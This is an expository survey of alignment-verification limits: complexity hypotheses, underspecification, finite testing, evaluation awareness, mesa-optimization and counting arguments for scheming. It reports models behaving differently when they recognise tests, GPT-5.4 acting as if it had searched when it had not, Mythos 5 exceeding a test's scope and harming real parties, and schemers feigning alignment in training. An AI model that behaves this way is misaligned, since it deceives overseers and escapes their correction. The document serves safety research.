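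*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of the conclusions drawn from ETH also follow, with slightly weaker bounds, from a weaker hypothesis proposed in 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. This hypothesis is also unproved, but the new method doesn't violate it. It excludes methods whose exponent grows like n⁰·⁹⁹, or any other power of n below 1. For example, when the task is to find a round trip through all n points of a flat network, ETH excluded every method whose exponent grows more slowly than √n. The Satisfiability Hypothesis still excludes exponents like n⁰·⁴⁹.

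In other cases the conclusion drawn from ETH was false. Cluster Editing is the problem of deciding whether at most k changes to a record of who knows whom would divide people into groups in which everyone knows everyone else. Researchers had conjectured that a method exists whose running time is less than exponential in k, and others had proved that no such method exists if ETH is true. The disproof of ETH reopened the question, and *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) then proved, with a separate argument, that such a method exists.

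None of this makes 3-SAT easier in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's method amounts to an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ choices and clauses, far more than any computer could store. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that a family of related methods gains nothing below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ choices. Statements about how running time eventually grows don't determine how long a problem takes at the sizes people use. ETH was also a statement of this kind, so even when people believed it, it never showed that checking a particular AI system would take too long.

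### Which limits on alignment relied on it

Most of the results in this section don't depend on ETH, but two theorems about AI do. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) used it to argue that an existing method for a basic verification problem was close to the best possible. That method's running time rises steeply with the number of layers and inputs. With ETH gone, the method still works, but the argument that nobody can do much better has lost its support.

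The other theorem, in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025), states that a certain class of "alignment algorithms", which train a language model to earn high rewards, cannot be efficient. The proof assumes that even methods that use random numbers cannot solve 3-SAT in less than exponential time. The new method refutes this assumption too, because a method is allowed to ignore the random numbers. A weaker assumption might support the same conclusion, but someone would have to recheck the proof to find out.

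The table lists the hypotheses behind each result. BPP is the class of problems that methods using random numbers can solve quickly with a small chance of error.

| Result | Unproved hypothesis | Status of the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Alfonseca and colleagues: harm is undecidable | None | – |
| Melo and colleagues: alignment of arbitrary models is undecidable | None | – |
| Gumbau Mezquita: safety on all finite structures, and after self-modification, is undecidable | None | – |
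| Gumbau Mezquita: some fixed finite systems are too slow to verify | P ≠ PSPACE | Open |
| Agarwal: no method verifies every network quickly | P ≠ NP | Open |
| *The Alignment Trap*: no method verifies perfect safety quickly | P ≠ NP | Open |
| *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* | P ≠ NP | Open |
| Soltanalian: random noise does not make verification easy | NP is not contained in BPP | Open |
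| *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*: the known method is nearly the best | ETH | False |
| *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*: certain training methods cannot be efficient | ETH for methods using random numbers | False |

A proof that P = NP would refute the open hypotheses about NP. It would not affect the undecidability theorems or Agarwal's separate theorem about finite testing.

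Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a list, written two years earlier, of its author's reasons for believing unproven hypotheses about how hard problems are to compute. One reason for believing P ≠ NP was that many people had tried and failed to find a fast method for an NP-complete problem. He gave the same reason for two other hypotheses, about how fast one can find three numbers that add up to zero and how fast one can find shortest routes. AI-assisted work refuted both in October 2026, so a long record of human failure is weaker evidence than it seemed. His other reason for believing P ≠ NP, which he found more compelling, was that a fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. He had no comparable reason for the other two hypotheses, so P ≠ NP still has better support than they had. Computational Complexity's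 *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) lists P versus NP among the questions that AI has not solved.

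## Underspecification and what finite testing leaves undecided

Developers who can't analyse a large network exactly can still test it on some inputs and draw conclusions about inputs they haven't tried. Underspecification makes this risky, because models that do equally well on the tests may behave differently on other inputs.

### Equally accurate models that behave differently

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 image classifiers identically except for the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in training. Accuracy on ordinary test pictures averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures barely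 predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones.

The variation among the classifiers matters more than the drop in their accuracy. Sometimes the training data contain a misleading pattern that every accurate model learns. For example, one skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions, because the ink did predict the diagnosis. If a pattern like that had caused the failures here, all 50 classifiers would have failed to about the same degree. How badly each one failed depended instead on its random seed, because the training data did not determine it.

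The same thing happened in other applications. Ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease differed more on images from a type of camera not used in training than on the standard test images. D'Amour and colleagues also trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to rate how similar two sentences are. All of them produced ratings close to human ratings, but some relied heavily on gender stereotypes, for instance by rating "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking". Others relied on them much less. The correlation between a version's gender associations and the real share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

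In each case, a further test revealed the difference. D'Amour and colleagues therefore recommend testing explicitly for every behaviour that an application requires. Such tests cover only conditions that someone has thought of, and in their image experiments, good performance under one kind of distortion was a poor predictor of good performance under another.

Training a large modern language model 50 times would be extremely expensive, so it is more practical to ask how well tests of a single model predict its behaviour in use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) studied this with OpenAI's GPT-5 series in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They tried to predict whether different kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common with each new model. One method used prompts to which earlier models had responded badly. The other took ordinary past conversations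 and had the new model write the next reply. Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the first method predicted the right direction 54% of the time and the second 92%.

The second method was much more informative than the first, but it still made large errors and left a lot undecided. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 such cases per 100,000 and found 35.2. The prediction was too low mainly because their simulation did not fully reproduce the real system. Across all the misbehaviours, the method was no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would be the same as the previous model's.

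### Which comes first, the questions or the cutoff?

Agarwal illustrates the theorem about finite testing with toy programs. Each program has a threshold θ, answers 1 if its input x exceeds θ, and is aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Suppose a tester runs each program on x = 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9. Every program with a threshold below 0.1 answers 1 each time, whether or not it is aligned. To be sure of never passing a misaligned program, the tester has to reject all of these programs, including every aligned one.

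Agarwal proves that for any n questions, there is a cutoff for which the tester wrongly rejects a range of aligned programs at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide. With nine questions, that is at least 0.05. Agarwal places the cutoff in a gap between questions the tester has already chosen, so the proof does not show that any single cutoff would cause this error for every set of questions.

A tester who knows the cutoff needs only the one question at 0.05. Even a tester who learns the cutoff afterwards can beat Agarwal's bound by choosing each question based on the previous answer. Asking about 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75, and so on halves the range of possible thresholds each time. After nine questions, the range is 1/512 wide, or about 0.002. The bound therefore depends on the tester fixing all the questions in advance, although Agarwal states it for any deterministic method.

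| Method | Aligned programs it wrongly rejects |
|---|---|
| Nine evenly spaced questions, fixed in advance | All of them |
| Nine questions, each halving the remaining range | Some in a range at most 0.002 wide |
| One question, at x = 0.05 | Only θ = 0.05 |
| Reading θ directly | None |

The last row concerns another unstated restriction. Agarwal defines a checking procedure as something that receives the system itself, but the proof assumes that the procedure's verdict depends only on the system's answers. A procedure that can read θ only has to compare it with 0.05. Reading the parameters of a large network is far less informative, as Agarwal's separate theorem about computing time suggests, but the obstacle in that case is the difficulty of the analysis rather than the limited number of test questions.

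Read charitably, the theorem describes a tester who sees only behaviour, fixes the questions in advance and doesn't know where the bad behaviour begins. People who run a standard set of tests on a language model are in roughly this position. The toy example is easier than their task because every program in it has a single threshold, so an answer of 1 at x = 0.05 guarantees an answer of 1 for every larger number. Nobody knows a comparable rule that connects a language model's reply to one request with its replies to all the others.

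### Models that behave differently when tested

Asking the right question may not be enough if a model answers it differently in a test. Santos-Grueiro's theorem of February 2026 describes this problem, which he calls normative indistinguishability. He represents a model by the probability of each reply, given the conversation so far and any cues about whether it is taking place in a test. The theorem has three assumptions:

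1. The tester observes only a finite set of possible conversations.
2. The possible models include some whose behaviour depends on cues of being tested.
3. They also include two models that behave identically in every tested conversation but differently in others.

The proof compares the two models in the third assumption. For either one, the probability of a particular test transcript is

the sum, over all cues z, of P(z in a test) × P(the tester's messages) × P(the model's replies, given z).

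The first two factors are the same for both models because the tester is the same, and the third is the same by assumption. Any given transcript is therefore equally likely from either model, so no analysis of the transcripts can tell the models apart. Santos-Grueiro concludes that passing a test places a model in a group of models that look alike under that test, some of which may be misaligned.

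The third assumption is nearly the same as this conclusion. It is easy to accept for a large network, which can represent a very wide range of behaviour. The proof doesn't need the second assumption, because two models that ignore all cues could also agree on every tested conversation and differ elsewhere. But the second assumption matters a great deal in practice, and whether real models satisfy it is an empirical question.

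Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of conversations, and a tester tries it on 1,000 conversations drawn at random from ordinary use. If the model behaves as usual, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. If it can tell that it is being tested and always behaves well then, the tester will see no misbehaviour even in a million conversations. Finite testing is therefore quite good at finding common failures unless models respond to the test itself. Very rare failures are harder to find either way. As Williams and colleagues note, a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million.

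Santos-Grueiro illustrates the problem with simulated agents that must reach a goal without falling into lava. Guardrails always mark the danger in tests, but are present only half the time outside them. One agent always steers away from the lava, while another takes a risky shortcut when it detects few guardrails. Both failed in about 0.01% of test runs, but outside tests the first failed in 0.02% of runs and the second in 48%. This difference can arise without any intention to deceive. A tester who removed the guardrails would quickly find it, but would first have to suspect that the guardrails mattered.

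He also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to give one label when its instructions announced a test and another when they announced ordinary use. It did so perfectly on new requests. But when he reworded the instructions, it gave the "test" label in 458 of 1,440 test cases and 501 of 1,440 ordinary ones, and mostly gave neither label in the rest. It had learned to respond to particular wordings rather than to recognise tests. Santos-Grueiro argues that developers can't rely on a bias towards simple solutions to prevent this kind of switching, because about 1,500 examples were enough to teach it. But those examples demonstrated the switching itself, which developers don't normally include in training, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often ordinary training would produce it.

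A further result limits how much cues can affect behaviour. Suppose a model is equally likely to be in a test or in use, and let I be the mutual information, in nats, between everything it can observe and which of the two it is in. The rate of any behaviour can then differ between tests and use by at most √(2I). If the only clue is a signal that is right 60% of the time, I is about 0.02 and the maximum difference is 20 percentage points. If the signal is right 51% of the time, the maximum is two points. More realistic tests are therefore a partial solution, since a two-point difference still allows a harmful reply in one conversation in 50.

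### Do models recognise tests?

Researchers call a model's ability to recognise tests "evaluation awareness". The term means only that something in the model's output or internal activity distinguishes tests from ordinary use, and it needn't imply consciousness. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites an earlier finding that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could often identify alignment tests, and their purpose, from transcripts.

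More recent models recognise conventional tests very reliably. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from each kind of conventional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. In its reasoning, it mostly cited obvious features such as exam-style questions. It labelled its own replies to ordinary past conversations as tests at a rate much closer to the rate for real conversations.

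Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, came close to removing such clues from coding tests. They imitated the tools and message formats of a real coding assistant and gave models the kinds of task people had given it. When asked which of two transcripts came from a test, the best model was right 62% of the time and most did no better than chance. But the models could still recognise tests of whether they would sabotage safety research. An opportunity for sabotage is itself a clue, since models rarely meet one in ordinary work. Souly and colleagues point out that if such an opportunity did arise in real use, a model might suspect a test there too, in which case the test would be a fair guide to its behaviour.

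Models also show signs of recognising tests without being asked about them. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports figures that Anthropic obtained with natural language autoencoders, a method for describing a model's internal activity in ordinary sentences. The descriptions indicated suspicion of a test on about 26% of the problems in a standard coding benchmark and in 16% of tests for destructive actions, but in fewer than 1% of real conversations. According to Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, the model never stated this suspicion in the destructive-action tests.

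The same gap appears in other models. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, measured the internal activity of six open models. When they used this measure to compare a test prompt with an ordinary one, it correctly identified which was which more than 70% of the time for every model. Yet at most 6.1% of any model's outputs contained even a weak hint that it recognised a test. The test prompts came from benchmarks and the ordinary ones from real chats, so the measure may partly have detected differences in style. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Mythos 5 had significant evaluation awareness and did not always express it. Anthropic also found that another model, Sonnet 5, openly stated such awareness significantly more often than earlier models did.

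Recognising a test matters for safety only if it changes what the model does. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert misbehaviour, while adding reasoning about being tested reduced it. This is good evidence that recognition can cause better behaviour. *SayDo* (2026), which tested models that control simulated robots, found a similar pattern. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of those in which it didn't. The two sets of episodes may have differed in other ways, and suspicion did not always help. In one episode, the model reasoned that refusing might be the correct response in a test, but then carried out the hazardous instruction.

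There is substantial evidence that some current models behave differently when they recognise a test, but much weaker evidence for the theorem's case, in which an unsafe model behaves in tests exactly as a safe one would. A model that acts unsafely in 24% of the tests it recognises is easy to distinguish from a safe one, even though the tests underestimate the danger.

A single average isn't enough to work out how much tests underestimate the rate of misbehaviour in use. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this with two models, one that always shows some behaviour in tests and never in use, and one that shows it half the time in both. Averaged equally over tests and use, both models show the behaviour 50% of the time. Measuring the rates in tests and in use separately would tell the models apart. If tests were known to lower the rate of a misbehaviour by 20 percentage points, a tester who observed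 5% could infer 25% in use.

### What behaviour leaves open about preferences

The discussion so far concerns behaviour that nobody has observed. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour would not determine what it wants. This matters for proposals to have AI systems learn people's preferences by watching them.

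Suppose a man always chooses tea over coffee. He may prefer tea and choose what he prefers, he may prefer coffee but always pick what he likes less, or he may have no preference and take tea out of habit. All three explanations predict every choice he makes, so watching him for longer won't show which is true.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent's preferences by a reward function R, which assigns a value to each action in each situation. A planner p, which includes all the agent's biases and mistakes, turns R into behaviour π, so that p(R) = π. For any R, there is a planner that ignores its input and always produces π, so any preferences are compatible with the behaviour. An AI system that has to act on such evidence has no safe option, because whatever it does, its loss under some compatible reward function is at least half the largest loss possible.

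Scientists often choose among explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward function, and prove that this doesn't solve the problem. Take any explanation (p, R), and define a planner −p that reverses the sign of its input before applying p. Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π,

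so an agent with exactly opposite preferences behaves in the same way. Reversing a sign twice takes very little code, so the two explanations are almost equally simple.

Some explanations that seem absurd are almost as simple as possible. Any explanation of the behaviour π can be used to generate π, and a short addition turns π into the explanation "wants nothing and just does π". That explanation is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest one. The proof assumes a programming language in which these conversions are short, as they are in ordinary languages.

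Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation most people would accept is considerably more complex than these. They argue that it would have to include many details about human error, such as why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. If the conjecture is true, favoring simpler explanations leads to the wrong answer, and even if it is false, simplicity can't be used to distinguish a person's preferences from their opposites.

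They conclude that a system for learning preferences needs "normative assumptions", which no amount of observed behaviour can supply. Some of these assumptions are much more reasonable than others. The assumption that people always choose what is best for them is false. A common alternative is that people make random mistakes but choose better options more often. This works in many cases, but systematic mistakes then look like preferences, so a man who keeps forgetting his umbrella would seem to enjoy getting wet.

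A more modest assumption is that people usually do better by their own standards than if they chose the worst option available. Almost nobody would dispute this assumption, and it excludes the tea drinker who secretly wants coffee. One could also assume that people usually mean what they say about their wishes. Speech is behaviour, so the theorem applies to it too, but everyone relies on this assumption in daily life. Harder cases remain, such as whether someone who keeps smoking wants to smoke or is failing to stop. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions, with enough data, will be sufficient.

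The theorem is less of a problem for safety testing than for learning preferences, because someone who knew everything an AI system would ever do could judge whether it was safe without knowing its goals.

### Looking inside the model

Santos-Grueiro proposes looking at more than behaviour. Two models can give the same answers in every test while computing them differently, and his theorem doesn't cover a tester who can observe the computation. In principle this removes the problem, because a network's parameters determine its replies to every input, tested or not, but the tester still has to understand what the parameters or the internal activity mean.

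That requires a bridge premise, for example that a certain pattern of activity represents a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Some evidence supports such premises. When Heidari and colleagues artificially shifted models' internal activity in the direction associated with tests, the models' outputs showed more signs of evaluation awareness. Without this intervention, however, the strength of the internal signal hardly predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. The pattern may be related to recognising tests without being a reliable indicator of it.

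Audits for hidden objectives test the approach more directly. Researchers deliberately train a model to be misaligned, and auditors try to find out what is wrong with it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports an automated version, in which AI agents carried out the whole investigation. Agents with access to descriptions of the model's internal activity did better than agents using other methods, and could succeed even without the data used to train the misaligned model. Anthropic's researchers also used such descriptions to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They found cases in which the model apparently recognised a test without saying so, and checked these findings with independent methods.

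This supports the reply that internal evidence can add to behavioural evidence, which is enough to reject any argument that infers the limits of all checking from the limits of outside testing. It is weaker support for relying on such audits, because the auditors were looking for a fault that someone had deliberately put there, and an objective that arose by accident in training might look quite different. In an ordinary audit nobody knows whether there is a fault, so an auditor who finds none also needs to know how often the method misses an existing fault.

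## Mesa-objectives and arguments from counting possible goals

An audit for hidden objectives is worth doing only if training can give a model its own objective. Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that this can happen and that the objective may be one the developers did not intend, but they did not claim to prove that it will. Other writers have since tried to show that it is likely by counting the goals a model could acquire, and one of them has proved theorems based on this counting.

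### The argument of 2019

Set out as premises, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Training sometimes produces a model that searches among possible actions or plans and picks those that score best.
2. The standard by which such a model scores plans is a coherent objective, which also guides its behaviour in new situations.
3. Many different objectives would lead to equally good behaviour in training.
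4. Training sometimes selects an objective that the developers did not intend.
5. Therefore a trained model may competently pursue an unintended objective when it meets situations unlike its training.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the danger with an agent that learns to find the door in a maze where every door happens to be red. The agent earns the same reward whether its goal is to reach a door or to reach something red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, it might go to either. Going to the red objects would be more worrying than getting lost, because the agent would still navigate mazes well but for the wrong purpose.

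Few people dispute that many objectives fit the training, which is an instance of underspecification. The claims about search and coherent objectives are more doubtful. Hubinger and colleagues write in a footnote that they assume search gives a model enough structure for a coherent objective. They consider this assumption reasonable but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. They also say that the conditions under which training produces such models are very poorly understood.

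Behaviour alone can't settle these questions, because one can describe anything, even a brick, as pursuing the objective of doing whatever it does. Hubinger and colleagues therefore distinguish the objective that a system's behaviour appears to serve from a mesa-objective, which the system actually uses in its search. Evidence of a mesa-objective has to come from inside the model.

### Search inside game-playing networks

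In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues looked for such evidence in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program. Leela normally combines a trained network with a search procedure that programmers wrote, but they studied the network alone. In positions with a single best line of play, they could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy. Interfering with the activity on the squares of future moves harmed the network's choice of its present move unusually badly. So the network looks ahead and uses what it finds. But they did not test whether it compares several lines of play, which search in the 2019 argument's sense requires.

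The evidence goes further for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push may make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) reverse-engineered a network that had learned the game from rewards, without a built-in planner. They found that many of its internal channels work like maps of the board. If a "right" channel is active at a square, a box that reaches it will move right.

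The network draws routes on these maps forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route hits an obstacle, a negative signal spreads back along it and erases its last few steps, which lets another route replace it. If two routes for a box remain, the one with the stronger activity suppresses the other.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by interfering with the network. Erasing what the 59 route channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The larger number of route channels doesn't fully explain the difference, since erasing a random 37 of them still reduced the share by 41.3%. By rewriting the movement channels, they could make the network take a different move of their choosing 88% of the time. After they strengthened the connections that extend routes, a network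 trained only on 10 × 10 boards solved a 40 × 40 puzzle. These results would be hard to explain if the account were badly wrong.

This is strong evidence for search. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a trained model that itself optimizes, but the evidence for an objective is less clear. The closest candidate is the strength of the activity along a route, which targets raise and obstacles lower. This strength does not depend on the route's length, even though the network lost 0.1 points for every step in training. The network usually takes the shorter route only because that route joins up first, and the experimenters used this to make it take the longer of two routes. Its internal standard therefore differs from the reward, though harmlessly. The standard is also built from boxes, walls and targets, and nothing in the experiments suggests that the network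 could pursue anything outside the game.

Language models are much harder to analyze. Taufeeque and colleagues mention work from 2023 arguing that transformers, the type of network behind language models, carry out linear regression on examples in their input. Fitting a line to numbers is a kind of optimization, but it isn't acting in the world. Taufeeque and colleagues consider it an open question whether modern AI agents internally optimize for a goal.

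### Behaviour that looks goal-directed

Most experiments on unintended goals study behaviour. The best known, by Lauro Langosco and colleagues in 2022, used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent still handled the obstacles well but tended to ignore the coin and run to the right-hand end.

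Placing the coin at random in only about 2% of the training levels was enough to correct this, and the agent learned the rule the experimenters wanted. Nobody could have been sure of that in advance, because many other rules also fit both the ordinary and the altered levels, such as "fetch the coin if it is in one of the places seen in training, and otherwise run right".

CoinRun supports the premises that several goals can fit the training and that training sometimes produces the wrong one. It doesn't show that the agent searches or has an internal objective, because running right and jumping over obstacles requires no plan. The remedy was easy, but only because the experimenters knew which feature to vary. Nobody can list all the features that happen to occur together in a language model's training.

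The newest findings on language models also concern behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked the model Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

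This incident is evidence of dangerous behaviour, but it leaves the question about mesa-objectives open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes it and three earlier incidents partly to poor operational security. It also names two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A critic whose complaints appear in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) says the company had previously told Congress that misconfiguration was a better explanation than "misaligned goals", and later backed away from that claim. But even if the behaviour was misaligned, a model that does harm while carrying out its assigned task need not have any objective beyond the task.

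| System | Internal search | Internal objective | Unintended goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess network | Looks ahead, but comparison of lines untested | Not shown | Not shown |
| Sokoban network | Yes | Partly, in the strength of its routes | Harmless difference from the reward |
| CoinRun agent | Not shown | Not shown | Yes, judging by behaviour |
| Mythos 5 in the UK test | Not shown | Not shown | Harmful means to an assigned task |

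### Counting schemers

The evidence so far supports the "may" in the 2019 argument's conclusion. A counting argument is meant to justify replacing it with "probably". The best-known example is in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. In this debate, a schemer is a model that pretends to be aligned during training in order to gain power later.

Suppose a model's only long-term goal is to own as many stamps as possible. If it understands that it is in training, it has a reason to behave well, because developers would otherwise change it and it would never get the stamps. The same reasoning works for a model that cares about coins or about nearly anything else. A model that isn't scheming has to have fairly specific goals to earn the same reward. This leads to what Carlsmith calls the strict counting argument:

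1. Among the models that do well in training, there are many more schemers than non-schemers.
2. Other things being equal, training is more likely to select a kind of model if there are more models of that kind.
3. Therefore, other things being equal, we should expect training to select a schemer.

Carlsmith prefers a weaker version, the hazy counting argument. On this version, there seem to be "lots of ways" for a model to end up as a schemer and still do well in training, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid all of them. He admits that the argument is "not especially principled", but he thinks some form of counting lies behind most of the other arguments for expecting scheming.

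### The same reasoning predicts overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer the counting argument with a parody about overfitting. A network overfits if it does well on its training data and badly on new data. In the parody, a network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs. So more networks overfit, and other things being equal, we should expect training to select one of them.

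The numbers come from an experiment in which a network learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of possible functions has about 430 million digits. Of all the functions that fit the 992 problems in the training data, the share that gets even half of the remaining problems right is too small for ordinary mathematical software to compute. Yet networks do learn to answer addition problems they haven't seen.

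Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalize badly, so an inability to represent such functions can't explain why networks generalize well. Goldstein's group rewarded networks for doing badly on data held back from training. The resulting networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but were right on fewer than 53% of new examples, when guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training passed close to many such networks and ended at one that was right 98.5% of the time.

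The parody, like Guerzhoy's substitution test for the Ingenia theorem, reaches a conclusion that everyone knows is false. Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which the strict argument needs to get from "more numerous" to "more likely". The strict argument fails without an account of how training selects among goals.

The evidence that training avoids overfitted networks gives very little reason to think that scheming is improbable. An overfitted network fails on new examples of the same kind as its training data, so developers notice. But a successful schemer does well on such examples, because it behaves well whenever it appears to be in training or a test.

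Belrose and Pope nevertheless put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, a figure that needs its own support, which they offer only briefly. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply at a subtle sign that it could escape. Deep networks also behave like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with long chains of reasoning. Both points have some force, but some recent models already behave differently when they recognise a test, and recent models can write out long chains of reasoning instead of completing them in a single pass through the network.

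Carlsmith's hazy argument is a better guide here, if one reads it as a claim about what ignorance justifies. Someone who doesn't know whether a river contains crocodiles has no grounds for putting the probability at either 50% or 0.1%, but would be wise to find out before swimming. Belrose and Pope object that a hazy argument for overfitting would have sounded just as reasonable, and turned out to be wrong. That is true, but it was reasonable for researchers to take overfitting seriously before they had seen large networks generalize, and they stopped worrying once they had experimental evidence against it. The hazy argument similarly justifies taking scheming seriously at first, though it doesn't justify a specific probability, and it should carry less weight as direct evidence comes in.

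### Does a model have a place for its goal?

Counting goals also presupposes that goals are the right things to count. Carlsmith notes that some discussions of scheming treat a model as an engine for achieving goals with a separate slot for the goal, so that the goal could be changed without changing the engine. Belrose and Pope think training is unlikely to produce such a model, because an engine that can serve any goal has to keep information that is useless for its current goal and can't use shortcuts that work for only one task.

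They add that even a model with an explicit objective might not pursue it in the way people fear. In their example, a hospital system asks a language model for many possible plans for an operation, and a classifier picks the plan that looks least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. This system searches for plans that meet an objective, but if it considers more and more of them, it will end up with ones that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as having the staff clean the operating theatre constantly and never operate. It has no particular tendency to find plans like blackmailing the hospital's administrators, because the classifier learned from ordinary medical plans and wouldn't give blackmail an especially good score.

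This is a good objection to the premise that search comes with a coherent objective. The Sokoban network fits it too, since its objective is hard to separate from the mechanism that finds routes. The objection is weaker as reassurance, because a hospital that never operates is a serious failure, and because the example concerns a simple selection step added to a language model, which may be a poor guide to systems that plan over long periods.

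### Counting programs instead of functions

Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope's parody counts functions when it should count networks, because training selects a network and many networks can compute the same function. A simple function leaves more of a network's parameters free to vary, so more networks compute it.

Suppose every program is 20 binary digits long. If a function needs only five of them, the other 15 can take any values, so 2¹⁵ = 32,768 programs compute it. If a function needs 18, only four programs do. A program picked at random will therefore usually compute a simple function. A function that adds correctly on every problem is much simpler than one that adds correctly on 992 problems and answers at random elsewhere, so counting programs predicts generalization. This agrees with experiments by Mingard and colleagues, in which networks with random parameters tended to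 compute simple functions.

The count rescues counting arguments from the parody, but it doesn't automatically favour schemers. Suppose that it takes 30 digits to write down the goal the developers intend, and that almost any other setting of those digits gives a goal for which scheming pays. There are then about a billion schemers for each aligned program. But suppose also that a schemer needs s extra digits of machinery, for example to keep track of what the developers expect to see. Each extra digit halves the number of schemers of a given length, so the ratio of schemers to aligned programs is about

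2^(30 − s).

With ten extra digits, schemers still outnumber aligned programs by a million to one. With 30, there are equally many of each, and with 40, there are about a thousand aligned programs for each schemer. Nobody has measured either quantity in a real network, and small changes in them change which group is larger.

In the discussion that followed the essay, defenders of the counting argument replied that any AI system powerful enough to be dangerous must be able to plan and deceive, so a schemer needs no extra machinery. They may be right about the ability, but a schemer also has to use it throughout training, which takes computation that an honest model can use for the task. If training favours functions that are quick to compute as well as short to describe, schemers lose some of their advantage. A critic in the same discussion asked why training should produce an arbitrary goal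 when it could produce the simplest one that fits. The defenders answered that every goal fits if the model schemes, and that the simplest goal is very unlikely to be the one people want.

Both sides in this exchange are arguing about inductive bias. Once the count weights each kind of model by how strongly training favours it, those weights determine the conclusion, and their values are an empirical question.

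### Do safe networks have measure zero?

Jasper Yao's *The Alignment Trap* tries to prove that safe models are rare, and one of its results comes purely from counting. Four yes-or-no inputs have 16 possible combinations, and there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 functions that answer yes or no to each combination. If exactly one function is safe, the safe fraction is one in 65,536, and it shrinks extremely fast as the number of inputs grows. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption that only one function is safe. If a wrong answer were dangerous for only one of the 16 combinations, half of the functions would be safe.

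The paper's central geometric claim is that safe networks have measure zero among all possible settings of a network's parameters. A line on a flat surface has measure zero because it has no area, so a dart thrown at random has no chance of landing exactly on it. If safe networks were like that, setting the parameters at random would have no chance of producing one.

The theorem concerns networks built from ReLUs. Its proof assigns each network a safety margin that changes continuously with the parameters, and a network counts as safe if its margin is at least some amount ε. Yao then argues that a small adjustment in the right direction always brings the margin below ε, so there are unsafe networks arbitrarily close to every safe one.

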